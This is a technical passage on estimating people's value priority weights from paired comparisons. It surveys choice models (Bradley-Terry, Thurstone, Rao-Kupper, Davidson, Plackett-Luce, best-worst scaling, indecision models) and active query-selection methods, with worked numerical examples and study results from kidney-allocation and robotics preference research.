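Realistic options mix several values in different amounts. Only comparisons between such options show how much of one value a person will give up for another, which is what priority weights measure. These options take longer to read, and the researcher must decide which value each feature represents. In the kidney surveys, for example, a respondent who favours the lighter drinker may expect the transplant to last longer or may blame heavy drinkers for their illness. The answer is the same either way, so the researcher decides whether to call the value "medical benefit" or "responsibility". Single-value comparisons can at least show whether respondents share the researcher's interpretation.

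*Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* draws a similar distinction between tasks that compare attributes, levels of attributes and whole alternatives. If a study has room for two stages, it makes sense to compare names first, to find out which values belong on the list, and then mixed options, to estimate the weights.

### Which pairs to include

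If one option is better on every value, anyone with non-negative weights should prefer it, so the choice reveals almost nothing about their priorities. For a pair that differs by (1, 1), a person with weights of 2 and 1 has log-odds of 3 and picks the better option 95% of the time. Repeating the question would show how often the person slips, and so the sum of the two weights, but not which weight is larger. Each answer also carries little information of any kind, because the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information is only 0.045. It is 0.25 for a pair that differs by (1, −2), on which the same person is evenly split. A few one-sided pairs are useful for catching inattentive respondents, but the other questions should make values conflict.

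One-sided pairs can also have an odd effect on the fit. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which somebody prefers an option with features (1, 0) to one with features (2, 0). Fitting this answer lowers the weight on the first feature, which lowers the score of the chosen option, while an option with features (0, 1) keeps its score. The paper treats this as a defect and proves that it cannot happen under certain conditions on the features, for example when the only feature is which of several categories an option belongs to. The effect is less strange when estimating priority weights, since choosing less safety is evidence that safety counts for little. But a misclick or an unlisted value is a more likely explanation, and the researcher should check for these before letting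 the answer lower the weight.

Values that rise and fall together are hard to tell apart. Safe routes are often also comfortable, and a person who always picks them could care about either. If the differences in safety and comfort have a correlation of 0.9 across the pairs, the variance of each estimated weight is about 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.3, times what it would be with no correlation. The study then needs roughly five times as many answers for the same precision. Including routes that are safe but uncomfortable, and others that are comfortable but unsafe, reduces the correlation. Drawing each attribute separately at random also removes it, but produces some implausible options.

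The table shows a good and a bad design for three values. Each entry gives the first option's lead over the second on safety, sustainability and efficiency, in that order.

| Pair | Good design | Bad design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, −2) | (1, 1, −2) |
| 4 | (1, −1, −1) | (2, 2, −3) |

In the bad design, the first pair involves no conflict. Safety and sustainability also move together in all four pairs, so the answers can determine only the sum of their weights. Someone with weights of 1.5 on safety and 1 on sustainability would answer exactly like someone with weights of 0 and 2.5.

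The good design identifies all three weights. Suppose they are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the researcher collects 100 answers to each pair. The difference between the first two weights then has a standard error of 0.21, and the difference between the last two has a standard error of 0.17. Both true differences are 0.5, so they are 2.4 and 3.0 standard errors from zero.

Learning the ratios of the weights requires the unequal trades in pairs 3 and 4. If every pair were an even swap, (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) or (1, 0, −1), the answers would give only the order of the weights, as with the (1, −1) pairs in the previous section.

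A fixed design should also cover a range of exchange rates, such as one for one, one for two and one for four, because researchers learn most from a pair when the person is nearly indifferent between the options. A researcher who can compute between questions can instead choose each pair based on the previous answers.

When every value name or option has its own separate score, the pairs must also form a connected network, as the previous section explained. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that a model with ties also depends on such a condition. Two pairs are enough to connect three value names, but only the third pair can reveal that a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Nine pairs arranged in a chain would connect ten names, but the estimated difference between the two ends would have nine times the variance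 of a single link, and one careless answer in the middle would shift the scores of all the names beyond it. It is better to compare every name with many others, equally often.

### Forced choices and the shape of the curve

A forced choice allows two answers, and the Bradley-Terry model fits them directly. Thurstone's alternative, the probit model, uses a bell curve instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. Dividing logistic scores by about 1.7 matches the scales, and the two models' probabilities then differ by at most about one percentage point.

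The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models differ for lopsided pairs. If a person picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts x over z 98.8% of the time and Thurstone's predicts 99.5%. When one option leads by 6 on the logistic scale, the chance of picking the worse option is about 1 in 400 under the Bradley-Terry model and 1 in 4,700 under Thurstone's. A single mistaken answer on such a pair therefore shifts the weights much more when they are fitted with Thurstone's (probit) model.

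The choice of curve hardly matters when the pairs are close calls. It matters when many pairs are one-sided, or when people choose among three or more options that resemble each other. A probit model can avoid the red-bus problem by allowing correlated errors. Weights from the two models are also on different scales, so they need rescaling before anyone compares them.

### Ties

Some people cannot choose because the options seem equally good. Coding such an answer as half a win for each side, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, is simple, but it gives no estimate of how often ties should occur. Two classical models do. Write π(x) and π(y) for the options' strengths, as before. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that

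P(x over y) = π(x) / (π(x) + θπ(y)),

with θ at least 1, and the same formula with x and y exchanged for the opposite answer. Whatever probability is left over goes to a tie. Davidson proposed in 1970 that the answers "x", "y" and "tie" have probabilities in the ratio

π(x) : π(y) : ν√(π(x)π(y)),

with ν at least 0. With θ = 1 or ν = 0, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

With θ = 2 and ν = 1, options of equal strength tie a third of the time in both models. Let x be three times as strong as y.

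| Model | x | y | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Davidson | 52% | 17% | 30% |

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) gives a different rationale for each model. Rao and Kupper supposed that a judge may fail to perceive a small difference, so the judge chooses only when the perceived gap passes a threshold. Davidson wanted to keep Luce's axiom, and in his model the odds of x over y among decided answers are still 3 to 1, whereas in the Rao-Kupper model they rise to 4.2 to 1.

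This difference affects whether a tie button is worth having. At equal strengths, an answer in the Rao-Kupper model carries about a fifth more Fisher information about the score difference than a forced choice does, because a tie shows that the perceived gap was small. In Davidson's model, an answer carries a third less than a forced choice, as if the person had skipped every tied question. In both models, frequent ties on a pair suggest that its options are close in total score. If a person often declares a tie on a pair that differs by (1, −2), the first weight is probably about twice the second.

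People differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging aesthetic quality, the share of ties ranged from none to 25.7% across judges, and those who declared the most ties agreed least with the consensus. This suggests estimating the tie parameter (θ or ν) separately for each person who has given enough answers. With a single shared value, a cautious respondent would appear to have weak priorities.

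### Graded answers and the Tournesol project

A graded answer records how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Tournesol, a Swiss association, collects such answers on a large scale. Its contributors compare two YouTube videos and use a slider from −10 to 10 to show which one they would recommend more widely. *Tournesol* (2021), an early paper on the project, points out that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model discards much of this information. For example, a rating of 0 has no effect on the model's scores, even though it means the contributor judged the two videos equally good.

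Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, solve this with a family of models. Let r be the answer, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and let Δ be the first option's lead in total score. Then

P(r) is proportional to f(r) × exp(rΔ),

where f, the root law, describes how people answer when the two options are equally good. If only −1 and 1 are possible and f treats them alike, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds of 2Δ instead of Δ. A researcher who wants priority weights can replace Δ with the weighted sum of differences in alignment score, as before.

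On a five-point scale with a flat root law and a lead of 1, the model gives the grades −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 probabilities of 6%, 10%, 16%, 26% and 43%.

Tournesol's own version allows every value between −1 and 1, again with a flat root law. The average answer is coth Δ − 1/Δ. On the slider's scale, this is about 3 for a lead of 1, about 5 for a lead of 2 and about 8 for a lead of 5. An answer of 10 would imply an infinite lead, so *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), which describes the platform's scoring system, adds a penalty on large scores. A flat root law is mathematically convenient but hard to believe, because it implies that people who find two videos equally good would choose 10 as often as 0. The family also includes root laws that peak at 0, which seem more realistic.

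With such a penalty, a more favourable answer for an option never lowers its score under any model in the family, provided the scores are free-standing. This can fail when scores are weighted sums of features, as the example with (1, 0) and (2, 0) showed. If the scale has end points, a single answer can shift the scores only by a limited amount, which helps on a website where misclicks are common.

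In simulations with 500 options, Fageot and colleagues found that adding grades to the scale reduced the error in the scores, until it levelled off near the error for a continuous scale. Tournesol chose 21 grades as a compromise between precision and simplicity. The simulated respondents followed the model exactly, but real people may not be able to tell a 6 from a 7.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some evidence on how consistently people give graded answers. Ten people compared a language model's answers on a five-point scale and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better, but the sample is so small that the gap could be due to chance. The researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for testing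 their models. Doing the same when estimating priority weights would discard useful information, because slight preferences tend to come from pairs on which a person is almost undecided.

One person's "much better" may also be another's "slightly better". *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore compares stated strengths only among answers from the same person. Tournesol rescales each contributor's scores to match those of a reference group of active, trusted contributors. Neither method separates the size of a preference from noise in the choices, a limit that *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes for graded answers.

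### Best-worst choices and rankings

People can also compare more than two options at once. The standard model for a full ranking, Plackett-Luce, treats it as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then from what remains, and so on. At each step, each remaining option's chance of being picked is proportional to its strength. For three options a, b and c with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of the order a, b, c is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. With two options, Plackett-Luce is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

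A researcher can also break a ranking into pairs and fit a model to the pairs. Ranking five things yields ten pairs, but they are not independent, since a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Standard errors calculated as if they were independent will be too small.

In best-worst scaling, people see a small set of items and pick the most and least important. In a common model, the chance of picking a particular best and worst is proportional to the strength of the best divided by the strength of the worst. With the same three options, the chance of picking a as best and c as worst is 4/9.25, or 43%. These two choices from a set of five determine the order of seven of its ten pairs, leaving only the order of the middle three items unknown. The method reduces the number of questions more for longer lists. According to *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, scoring 50 items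 takes 1,225 questions if every pair must appear, but 50 with a best-worst design.

Surveys of Schwartz's ten values use 11 sets of five or six values. Each value appears in six sets, and each pair of values appears together in three. A value's score is the number of times a person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, divided by six. Scores run from −1 to 1.

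Lee and colleagues gave this survey to 404 Australians and the Schwartz Value Survey, which uses ratings, to another 202. Benevolence came first and power last in both. But four of the ten values had the same average rating, 4.36, whereas the best-worst scores ranged from 0.40 for benevolence to −0.55 for power. Schwartz's theory places the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The order of the values around the circle correlated with the theoretical order at 0.99 for best-worst choices and 0.73 for ratings.

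The ratings questionnaire also took 12 minutes longer, partly because it had 57 items to rate. When the researchers related the values to 20 everyday behaviours, ratings corrected for each person's average did about as well as best-worst choices. Best-worst choices therefore have a smaller advantage over corrected ratings than over raw ratings.

Best-worst choices were also more repeatable than rankings in the study by Liang and colleagues, with an average tau of 0.69 against 0.47 across all label conditions. When people ranked the values again, 81% put a different value in sixth place, compared with 54% in first place and 62% in tenth. The Plackett-Luce model predicts some of this, because a value in the middle can move either way and its neighbours are often close in strength. The best-worst survey took 8.6 minutes, against 4.6 for the ranking, and people made 22 choices instead of one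 ordering, so part of its reliability probably comes from averaging over more answers.

A later best-worst survey covered a longer list of Schwartz's values in 21 sets of five, so that every value appeared five times and every pair once. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that 92% of 2,875 respondents picked at least one value as most important in four or five of its five appearances. Over two years, the more important values tended to be more stable. The top of a person's list is therefore more trustworthy than the middle. In Liang and colleagues' survey, an average of 2.3 of the ten values per person were never picked as either most or least important, so those values all scored 0.

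### "I cannot decide"

People sometimes decline to choose for reasons other than a tie. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people in 15 cases which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The researchers called the patient with more votes in each case the majority patient.

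| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

In the group that had to choose, the majority patient received 83% of the votes. In the other group, the majority patient received 89% if the coin flips are dropped and 77% if they are split equally. Both figures differ significantly from 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the undecided people would have split about 71 to 29 in favour of the majority patient when forced, so on average they leaned towards that patient but preferred not to choose.

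The researchers then modelled several reasons for indecision. Each model gives every possible answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. In the first model, people flip a coin when the patients are too similar. If u(x) and u(y) are the person's total scores for the two patients, the answer "x" has a score of u(x) − u(y), "y" has a score of u(y) − u(x), and "coin" has a score equal to a threshold λ. When u(x) − u(y) is 1 and λ is 0.5, the probabilities of "x", "y" and "coin" are 57%, 8% and 35%.

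In another model, people flip a coin when neither patient seems a good enough candidate. The three answers have scores of u(x), u(y) and λ. If the patients' totals are 2 and 1, and λ is again 0.5, the person flips a coin 14% of the time. If the totals are 0 and −1, this rises to 55%, although the gap between the patients is still 1. The first model would give 35% in both cases. Frequent coin flips would be evidence of nearly equal totals in the first model and of low totals in the second.

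The remaining models cover people who hesitate because both patients are strong candidates, because the gap between them is large, or because neither patient is better on every attribute. In the last case, the person's values conflict, which is different from being indifferent.

To test the models, McElfresh and colleagues showed each of 132 people 40 random pairs of patients, let them flip a coin instead of choosing, and fitted every model to each person separately. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the "too similar" model fitted best for 27%, the model in which both patients are strong candidates for 21%, and the conflict model for none. A small neural network fitted best for 28%, but it typically predicted new answers worse than the other models did. These shares are rough because only 20 answers per person were available for fitting.

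The weights on age, drinking and dependants were similar whichever model the researchers used, which may be the more useful result for anyone estimating priorities. Why people are undecided matters a great deal for counting votes but, at least in this survey, apparently matters less for the weights.

Forcing people to choose can exaggerate how much a value matters to them. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A model fitted to the forced choices would therefore put a large weight on each drink, even though most people would rather ignore the difference.

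An option to avoid choosing doesn't help with every kind of respondent, however. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models a similar option and found that they rarely took it, whatever the wording. For people choosing between realistic options, a sensible default is probably to offer four answers: the two options, "about equally good", and "I would rather not choose". A further reason to keep the last two separate, given in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), is that indifference shows where a person is flexible, while conflict shows where they find the question morally difficult.

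| Format | Model | Information gained | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Bradley-Terry or Thurstone | Which option the person prefers | Small or absent preferences look strong |
| Choice with ties | Rao-Kupper or Davidson | Which options are nearly equal, and so the exchange rate between values | People differ in how readily they declare a tie |
| Graded strength | Generalised Bradley-Terry | How large the difference is | People use the scale differently, and strength is hard to separate from noise |
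| Best-worst choice | Strength of best divided by strength of worst | Seven of the ten pairs in a set of five | Values in the middle get similar scores |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | The order of the whole list | Middle ranks are unstable, and the implied pairs are not independent |
| "I cannot decide" | Indecision models | Where people hesitate | Different reasons for hesitating can produce the same answer |

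## Choosing the next question to save comparisons

Ten values make 45 pairs, but if respondents never made mistakes, a researcher would not have to ask about all of them. Someone who puts safety above comfort and comfort above speed must also put safety above speed. The ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, and no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders still possible, so guaranteeing the right one takes at least 22 questions. A sorting procedure that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 22. It saves about half the questions through active querying, which means choosing each comparison based on the answers so far.

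Noise greatly reduces the saving. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 22 are right is about 10%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 54%, but requires 66 questions, more than the 45 the researcher wanted to avoid. Information theory sets a minimum number of answers for any method. An answer that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits (a bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin). Identifying one of 3,628,800 possible orders takes 21.8 bits, so the researcher needs at least about 41 answers. If answers are right only 75% of the time, the minimum rises to about 115.

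These figures assume that all pairs are equally noisy. In the Bradley-Terry model, most mistakes occur between values of similar strength, so a researcher may rank most of the values quickly and then use dozens of answers trying to order two neighbours that hardly differ. It is often better to report those two as tied.

Active querying can save more comparisons when the options mix several values, because the researcher can then construct the pairs. Suppose one option offers one more unit of the first value and r fewer units of the second than the other option does. The choice between them shows whether the first value's weight is more than r times the second's. If the researcher always picks the r that halves the remaining range for the first value's share of the total weight, ten error-free answers narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. With ten settings of r fixed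 in advance, the answers could narrow it only to about an eleventh.

### The question loop

Active methods for estimating weights mostly follow the same steps.

1. Start with a probability distribution over the priority weights, for example one that treats all weights summing to 1 as equally likely.
2. Draw up candidate pairs, and score each by how useful its answer is likely to be.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest score.
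4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each set of weights by the probability it gave to the person's answer, then rescale so that the total is 1.
5. Stop if another answer would not be worth the trouble. Otherwise return to step 2.

Many of these methods come from robotics, where people compare two robot movements and measured features of the movements replace alignment scores. The starting distribution can also include other evidence. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), a person first demonstrates the task, and comparisons then refine the resulting distribution.

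The loop optimizes only the next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that, when the score is the expected information gain described below, this greedy approach gathers at least 95% as much information as the best sequence if it may ask about three times as many questions. This worst-case guarantee assumes a finite set of candidate pairs and a correct model of the person.

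### Uncertain answers and informative answers

The important decision is how to score the pairs. Choosing the pair whose answer is most uncertain under the current estimate can fail, as a small example shows.

Suppose the weights are equally likely to be (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8). To model a fairly consistent person, we multiply the difference in total score by 5, then convert it to a probability with the logistic function. For a pair that differs by (1, −1), the first weights give a score difference of 0.6, so the log-odds are 3 and the person has a 95% chance of choosing the first option. With the second weights, the chance is 5%. The table compares this pair with three others.

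| Difference between options | Chance of first option under (0.8, 0.2) | Chance under (0.2, 0.8) | Average chance | Expected volume removed | Expected information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 57% | 43% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The answer to the (1, 1) pair is predictable, so there is no reason to ask about it. The other three pairs all have an average chance of 50%, so a rule based on uncertainty ranks them equally. Yet the answer to the (1, −1) pair nearly settles which weighting is right, while the answer to the (0, 0) pair reveals nothing about it. For example, two routes with the same travel time and fuel use but different scenery would be a (0, 0) pair. The researcher cannot predict which route the person will take, and the choice doesn't show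 how the person weighs efficiency against sustainability.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, attribute this failure to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. An answer may be hard to predict because the researcher doesn't know the weights or because the person chooses almost at random. Asking another question can reduce only the first kind.

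### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed choosing the pair that removes the most volume from the probability distribution over weights. After an answer, each weighting's probability is multiplied by the probability of that answer under that weighting. The volume removed is the total probability lost before any rescaling.

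Write P̄(x) and P̄(y) for the average probabilities, over the current distribution, that the person picks x or y. If the person picks x, the volume removed is 1 − P̄(x), and likewise for y. The expected volume removed is therefore

P̄(x)(1 − P̄(x)) + P̄(y)(1 − P̄(y)) = 1 − P̄(x)² − P̄(y)².

This score is sensible when respondents make no mistakes. Each answer then either rules out a weighting or keeps it, and the best question rules out weightings that hold half the remaining probability, whichever answer is given. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions their method needs to converge. In a simulated driving task, the method also converged faster than methods that did not actively choose or construct their questions.

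With noisy answers, the formula has the same weakness as the uncertainty rule, because it depends only on the average probabilities. For the (0, 0) pair, either answer halves the unnormalized probability of every weighting, so their relative probabilities don't change. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options always attains the maximum score. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring pair tends to get stuck at more informative pairs before finding this useless one.

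Even when the options are not identical, they may be too similar for a person to distinguish. In an example from the same paper, a household robot is learning how fast to move and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much an answer is likely to reduce the researcher's uncertainty about the weights. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, in bits, is its entropy

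h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at p = 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The expected gain from comparing x with y is

h(P̄(x)) − average over w of h(P(x over y, given w)).

The first term is the researcher's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty due to choice noise, which would remain even if the researcher knew the weights. The best pair is one for which plausible weightings predict different answers, each with high confidence.

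For the (1, −1) pair, the first term is h(0.5) = 1. Under either weighting, the remaining uncertainty is h(0.95), or 0.28, so the gain is 0.72 bits. We can check this from the uncertainty about the weights, which starts at 1 bit because the two weightings are equally likely. If the person picks the first option, the probabilities become 95% and 5%, which leaves 0.28 bits. For the (0, 0) pair, both terms are 1 and the gain is zero.

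The direct calculation requires a new distribution over weights for each possible answer to every candidate pair. Houlsby and colleagues made the method practical by using the formula above, which requires only the current distribution and the entropies of yes-or-no answers. Bıyık and colleagues apply the formula to samples drawn from the distribution, with about the same computing effort as volume removal.

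This may seem to conflict with the earlier advice to ask about pairs on which a person is nearly indifferent. At the start, when very different weightings are plausible, the most informative pair is one on which each weighting makes a clear but different prediction. Later, the plausible weightings are close together, and the expected gain is approximately

p(1 − p)V / (2 ln 2),

where p is the chance of picking the first option and V is the variance of the difference in total score across the plausible weightings. The factor p(1 − p) favours near-indifference, as before, and V favours pairs that involve whatever the researcher still doesn't know.

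Maximizing information gain can also favor questions about the wrong thing. If the overall size of the weights is unknown, a pair that differs by (1, 1) counts as informative because it reveals how consistent a person is. Houlsby and colleagues show how to exclude such unwanted parameters by averaging the answer's probability over them before taking the entropy in the second term of the information gain. To learn priorities, a researcher would treat the overall size of the weights as unwanted and their ratios as the target.

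### Counting only the errors that affect a decision

The researcher may need only the order of the values, not the ratios between their weights. Suppose that only the weightings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) remain, and that they are equally likely. A pair that differs by (1, −3) has log-odds of 3 under the first weighting and −3 under the second, so comparing it gives 0.72 bits of information about which weighting is correct. But both weightings rank the first value higher, so the answer gives no information about the order.

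Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore treat weightings as equivalent when they have the same consequences, for example when they rank all options in the same order or give the same distribution of choices. In experiments on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task with real data, choosing questions this way did better than choosing them by ordinary information gain.

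Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, also focus on consequences, but take into account how bad each mistake would be. Regret is what a person loses when someone acts on the wrong weights. In the driver's choice between the city route and the highway, with weights that sum to 1, a driver who weighs efficiency three times as heavily as sustainability loses 0.025 points if sent along the highway. If the ratio is ten to one, the loss is 0.2, eight times as much. Both drivers prefer the city, but misjudging the second does more harm. Their rule picks questions that reduce the largest possible regret, measured as a ratio.

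These rules require the researcher to know how the weights will be used. Houlsby and colleagues note that a decision-based score often takes a lot of computation, and that the researcher may not know the eventual decision or may have several to make. A city that wants to use residents' priorities for many future policies is probably better off learning the weights themselves. A navigation app that only has to choose among three routes can stop asking questions once the same route is best under every plausible weighting. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes volume removal, information gain, a regret rule and Thompson sampling, so researchers can compare them on simulated respondents before choosing.

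### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop asking questions when the probability of one ordering passes a threshold such as 95%. Another is to subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected information, and stop when the result isn't positive for any pair. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this second rule is optimal for information gain. Questions tend to become less valuable as answers accumulate, so if no single question is worth asking now, a series of questions isn't either.

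In the running example, the first answer to a (1, −1) pair was worth 0.72 bits, and repeating the question would add only 0.16. If (1, −1) is the best pair available and a question must add at least 0.2 bits to justify the respondent's time, the researcher should ask once and stop. Someone has to set that threshold by judgment, because it can't be derived mathematically.

Both rules also depend heavily on the assumed choice noise. The example multiplied score differences by 5, so a single answer made one weighting 95% probable. If the correct factor is 1, the same answer makes it only 65% probable, and reaching 95% takes five more answers for it than against it. A researcher who assumes too little noise will stop too early and report too much confidence. Estimating the noise along with the weights helps, as does requiring a minimum number of questions.

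Bıyık and colleagues tested the cost-based rule with a lower cost for pairs that differ mainly on one feature, since people may find these easier to understand. In simulations, the rule stopped the questions close to the best time. However, this cost is a poor choice for learning priorities. In robotics, a comparison on one feature can reveal whether people like or dislike it, but with priority weights it is a one-sided pair.

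### Asking several questions at once

Computing the best next pair takes time, and researchers running a postal survey cannot wait for each answer before printing the next question. Batch methods choose several questions together and update the distribution only after all the answers arrive. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) introduced such a method for reward functions that are weighted sums of features. A later version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), explains that batches may need more questions in total, but each question takes less time to generate and researchers can collect the answers in parallel.

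It is better to score a batch of questions as a whole than to fill it with the pairs that have the highest individual scores, because those pairs tend to be near-copies of one another. Scored separately, two copies of the (1, −1) question appear to offer 1.45 bits, but together they provide only 0.89. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) formulates this as choosing, from a large random set of pairs, the k that together remove the most volume. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) uses a probability model that favours varied sets. The model scores a set with a determinant, which shrinks towards zero as two of the questions become more alike. The paper tunes the balance between usefulness and variety on 100 simulated sets of weights and tests it on another 100. Researchers could do the same before a survey, provided their simulated people resemble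 the real ones.

### Tests with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in simulations and with real participants. In simulations with 100 random sets of weights, information gain learned faster in all four tasks. Simulated respondents also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on, and allowing "about equal" as an answer reduced the errors further.

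Fifteen people then answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Everyone received 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Participants also saw the behaviour each method had learned for the car and the throwing robot, and on average preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

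These results support information gain over volume removal, but they don't show how many questions information gain saves compared with a good fixed design. Even in the simulations, it produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random pairs. The researchers also asked participants to rank the features first to encourage consistent answers. This ranking is reasonable when testing a robot, but in a study of values it might lead people to defend their stated ranking instead of judging each pair on its own.

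### When active querying helps with moral choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared active querying with random pairs in simulations of people with moral preferences. They were concerned that such people may violate the method's assumptions. Their evidence included a kidney-allocation study by Boestler and colleagues (2024), in which participants judged 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. Many participants' weights varied considerably from session to session. On some repeated pairs, 10 to 18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice.

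The basic simulated person adds up weighted features, as in the model of priority weights, except that the weights can be negative. Each person answers between 5 and 50 comparisons of options with 3 to 15 features. One active method, which the researchers call version-space learning, picks the pair closest to the current boundary between the two answers, where the answer is most uncertain. The other uses the information-gain rule of Houlsby and colleagues. The researchers fitted a linear model to the answers and measured how often it predicted the person's choices on 1,000 new pairs. They repeated each setup with 50 simulated people.

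Both active methods beat random questioning in every case when people had stable preferences, made no mistakes and fitted the linear model. The researchers then broke these assumptions in turn.

**Changing preferences.** Some simulated people changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 answers. They might start using only their most important feature, go from one feature to all of them, or switch to entirely new weights. With five features, the information-gain method often recovered and overtook random questioning. In one case where people simplified their preferences early, it did so within ten further answers. With ten features and a late change, both active methods did no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse. Old answers distort the fit for both active and random questioning, but in active methods they also lead to questions that suit the person's former weights. After milder changes,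 such as going from all features to the top four, both active methods recovered well and kept their advantage.

Other simulated people made choices that didn't fit the assumed model. Some used decision trees with rules such as "give priority to anyone over 50", some let the importance of one feature depend on another, and some considered features missing from the researcher's list. When the departures from the model were small, the active methods were still ahead of random questioning after 30 comparisons. As the departures grew, every method became less accurate, and the active methods' advantage shrank or disappeared. With decision trees and few features, the active methods were sometimes slightly worse than random questioning.

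The researchers added noise in two ways. Response noise is a random error added to the difference between the options' total scores, much as in Thurstone's model. Preference noise makes a person's weights vary slightly from question to question. With response noise, the information-gain method still outperformed random pairs even at high noise levels, while the uncertainty-based method lost its advantage. With preference noise, neither active method outperformed random questioning at almost any level tested.

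The size of the trade-offs probably explains why the two kinds of noise give different results. With response noise, a larger trade-off makes the person's answer clearer, so it makes sense for an information-gain rule to favor large differences. But under preference noise, doubling the difference between the options also doubles the random error, so the answer is no clearer. The rule then overestimates how informative extreme pairs are. If a person's answers are as inconsistent on large trade-offs as on small ones with the same proportions, that suggests preference noise.

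Keswani and colleagues suggest repairs such as discarding the earliest answers, giving recent ones more weight, or allowing for interactions between features. Each repair requires some idea beforehand of what will go wrong. They also call for experiments in which people answer both actively chosen and random questions.

Two features of the simulations limit what they imply for value priorities. First, weights could be negative, so part of the task was to learn whether each feature counted for or against an option. A researcher studying priority weights takes that direction as given. Second, random pairs are a weak baseline. A fixed set of pairs with well-chosen conflicts should do better, so active querying may have a smaller advantage over a carefully designed survey than these simulations indicate. Keswani and colleagues propose comparing active querying with a list of questions that were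 informative about earlier respondents.

### How a wrong model affects the questions

With a fixed survey, a researcher who discovers that the model was wrong can fit a better one to the same answers. Answers collected through active querying may be of little use for this, because the researcher chose the questions using the wrong model.

In the example with two possible weightings, the person's true weights might be (0.5, 0.5), which the researcher didn't consider. The person would then pick at random from a (1, −1) pair, but a single answer would still make the researcher 95% confident in either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), and a 95% stopping rule would end the interview. Asking more questions wouldn't reliably help, because each answer moves the log-odds between the two weightings by 3 in one direction or the other. After any odd number of answers, one weighting has a probability of at least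 95%. Adding more candidate weightings would solve this problem, but not the problem of a value the researcher left out.

A value missing from the list distorts predictions most on close calls. Suppose comfort is not on the list and adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the highway. When the model predicts a 95% chance of the highway, the actual chance is 98%, a difference few researchers would notice. When it predicts 50%, the actual chance is 73%. As its estimate becomes more precise, an active method tends to ask about close calls, where comfort influences the answer most.

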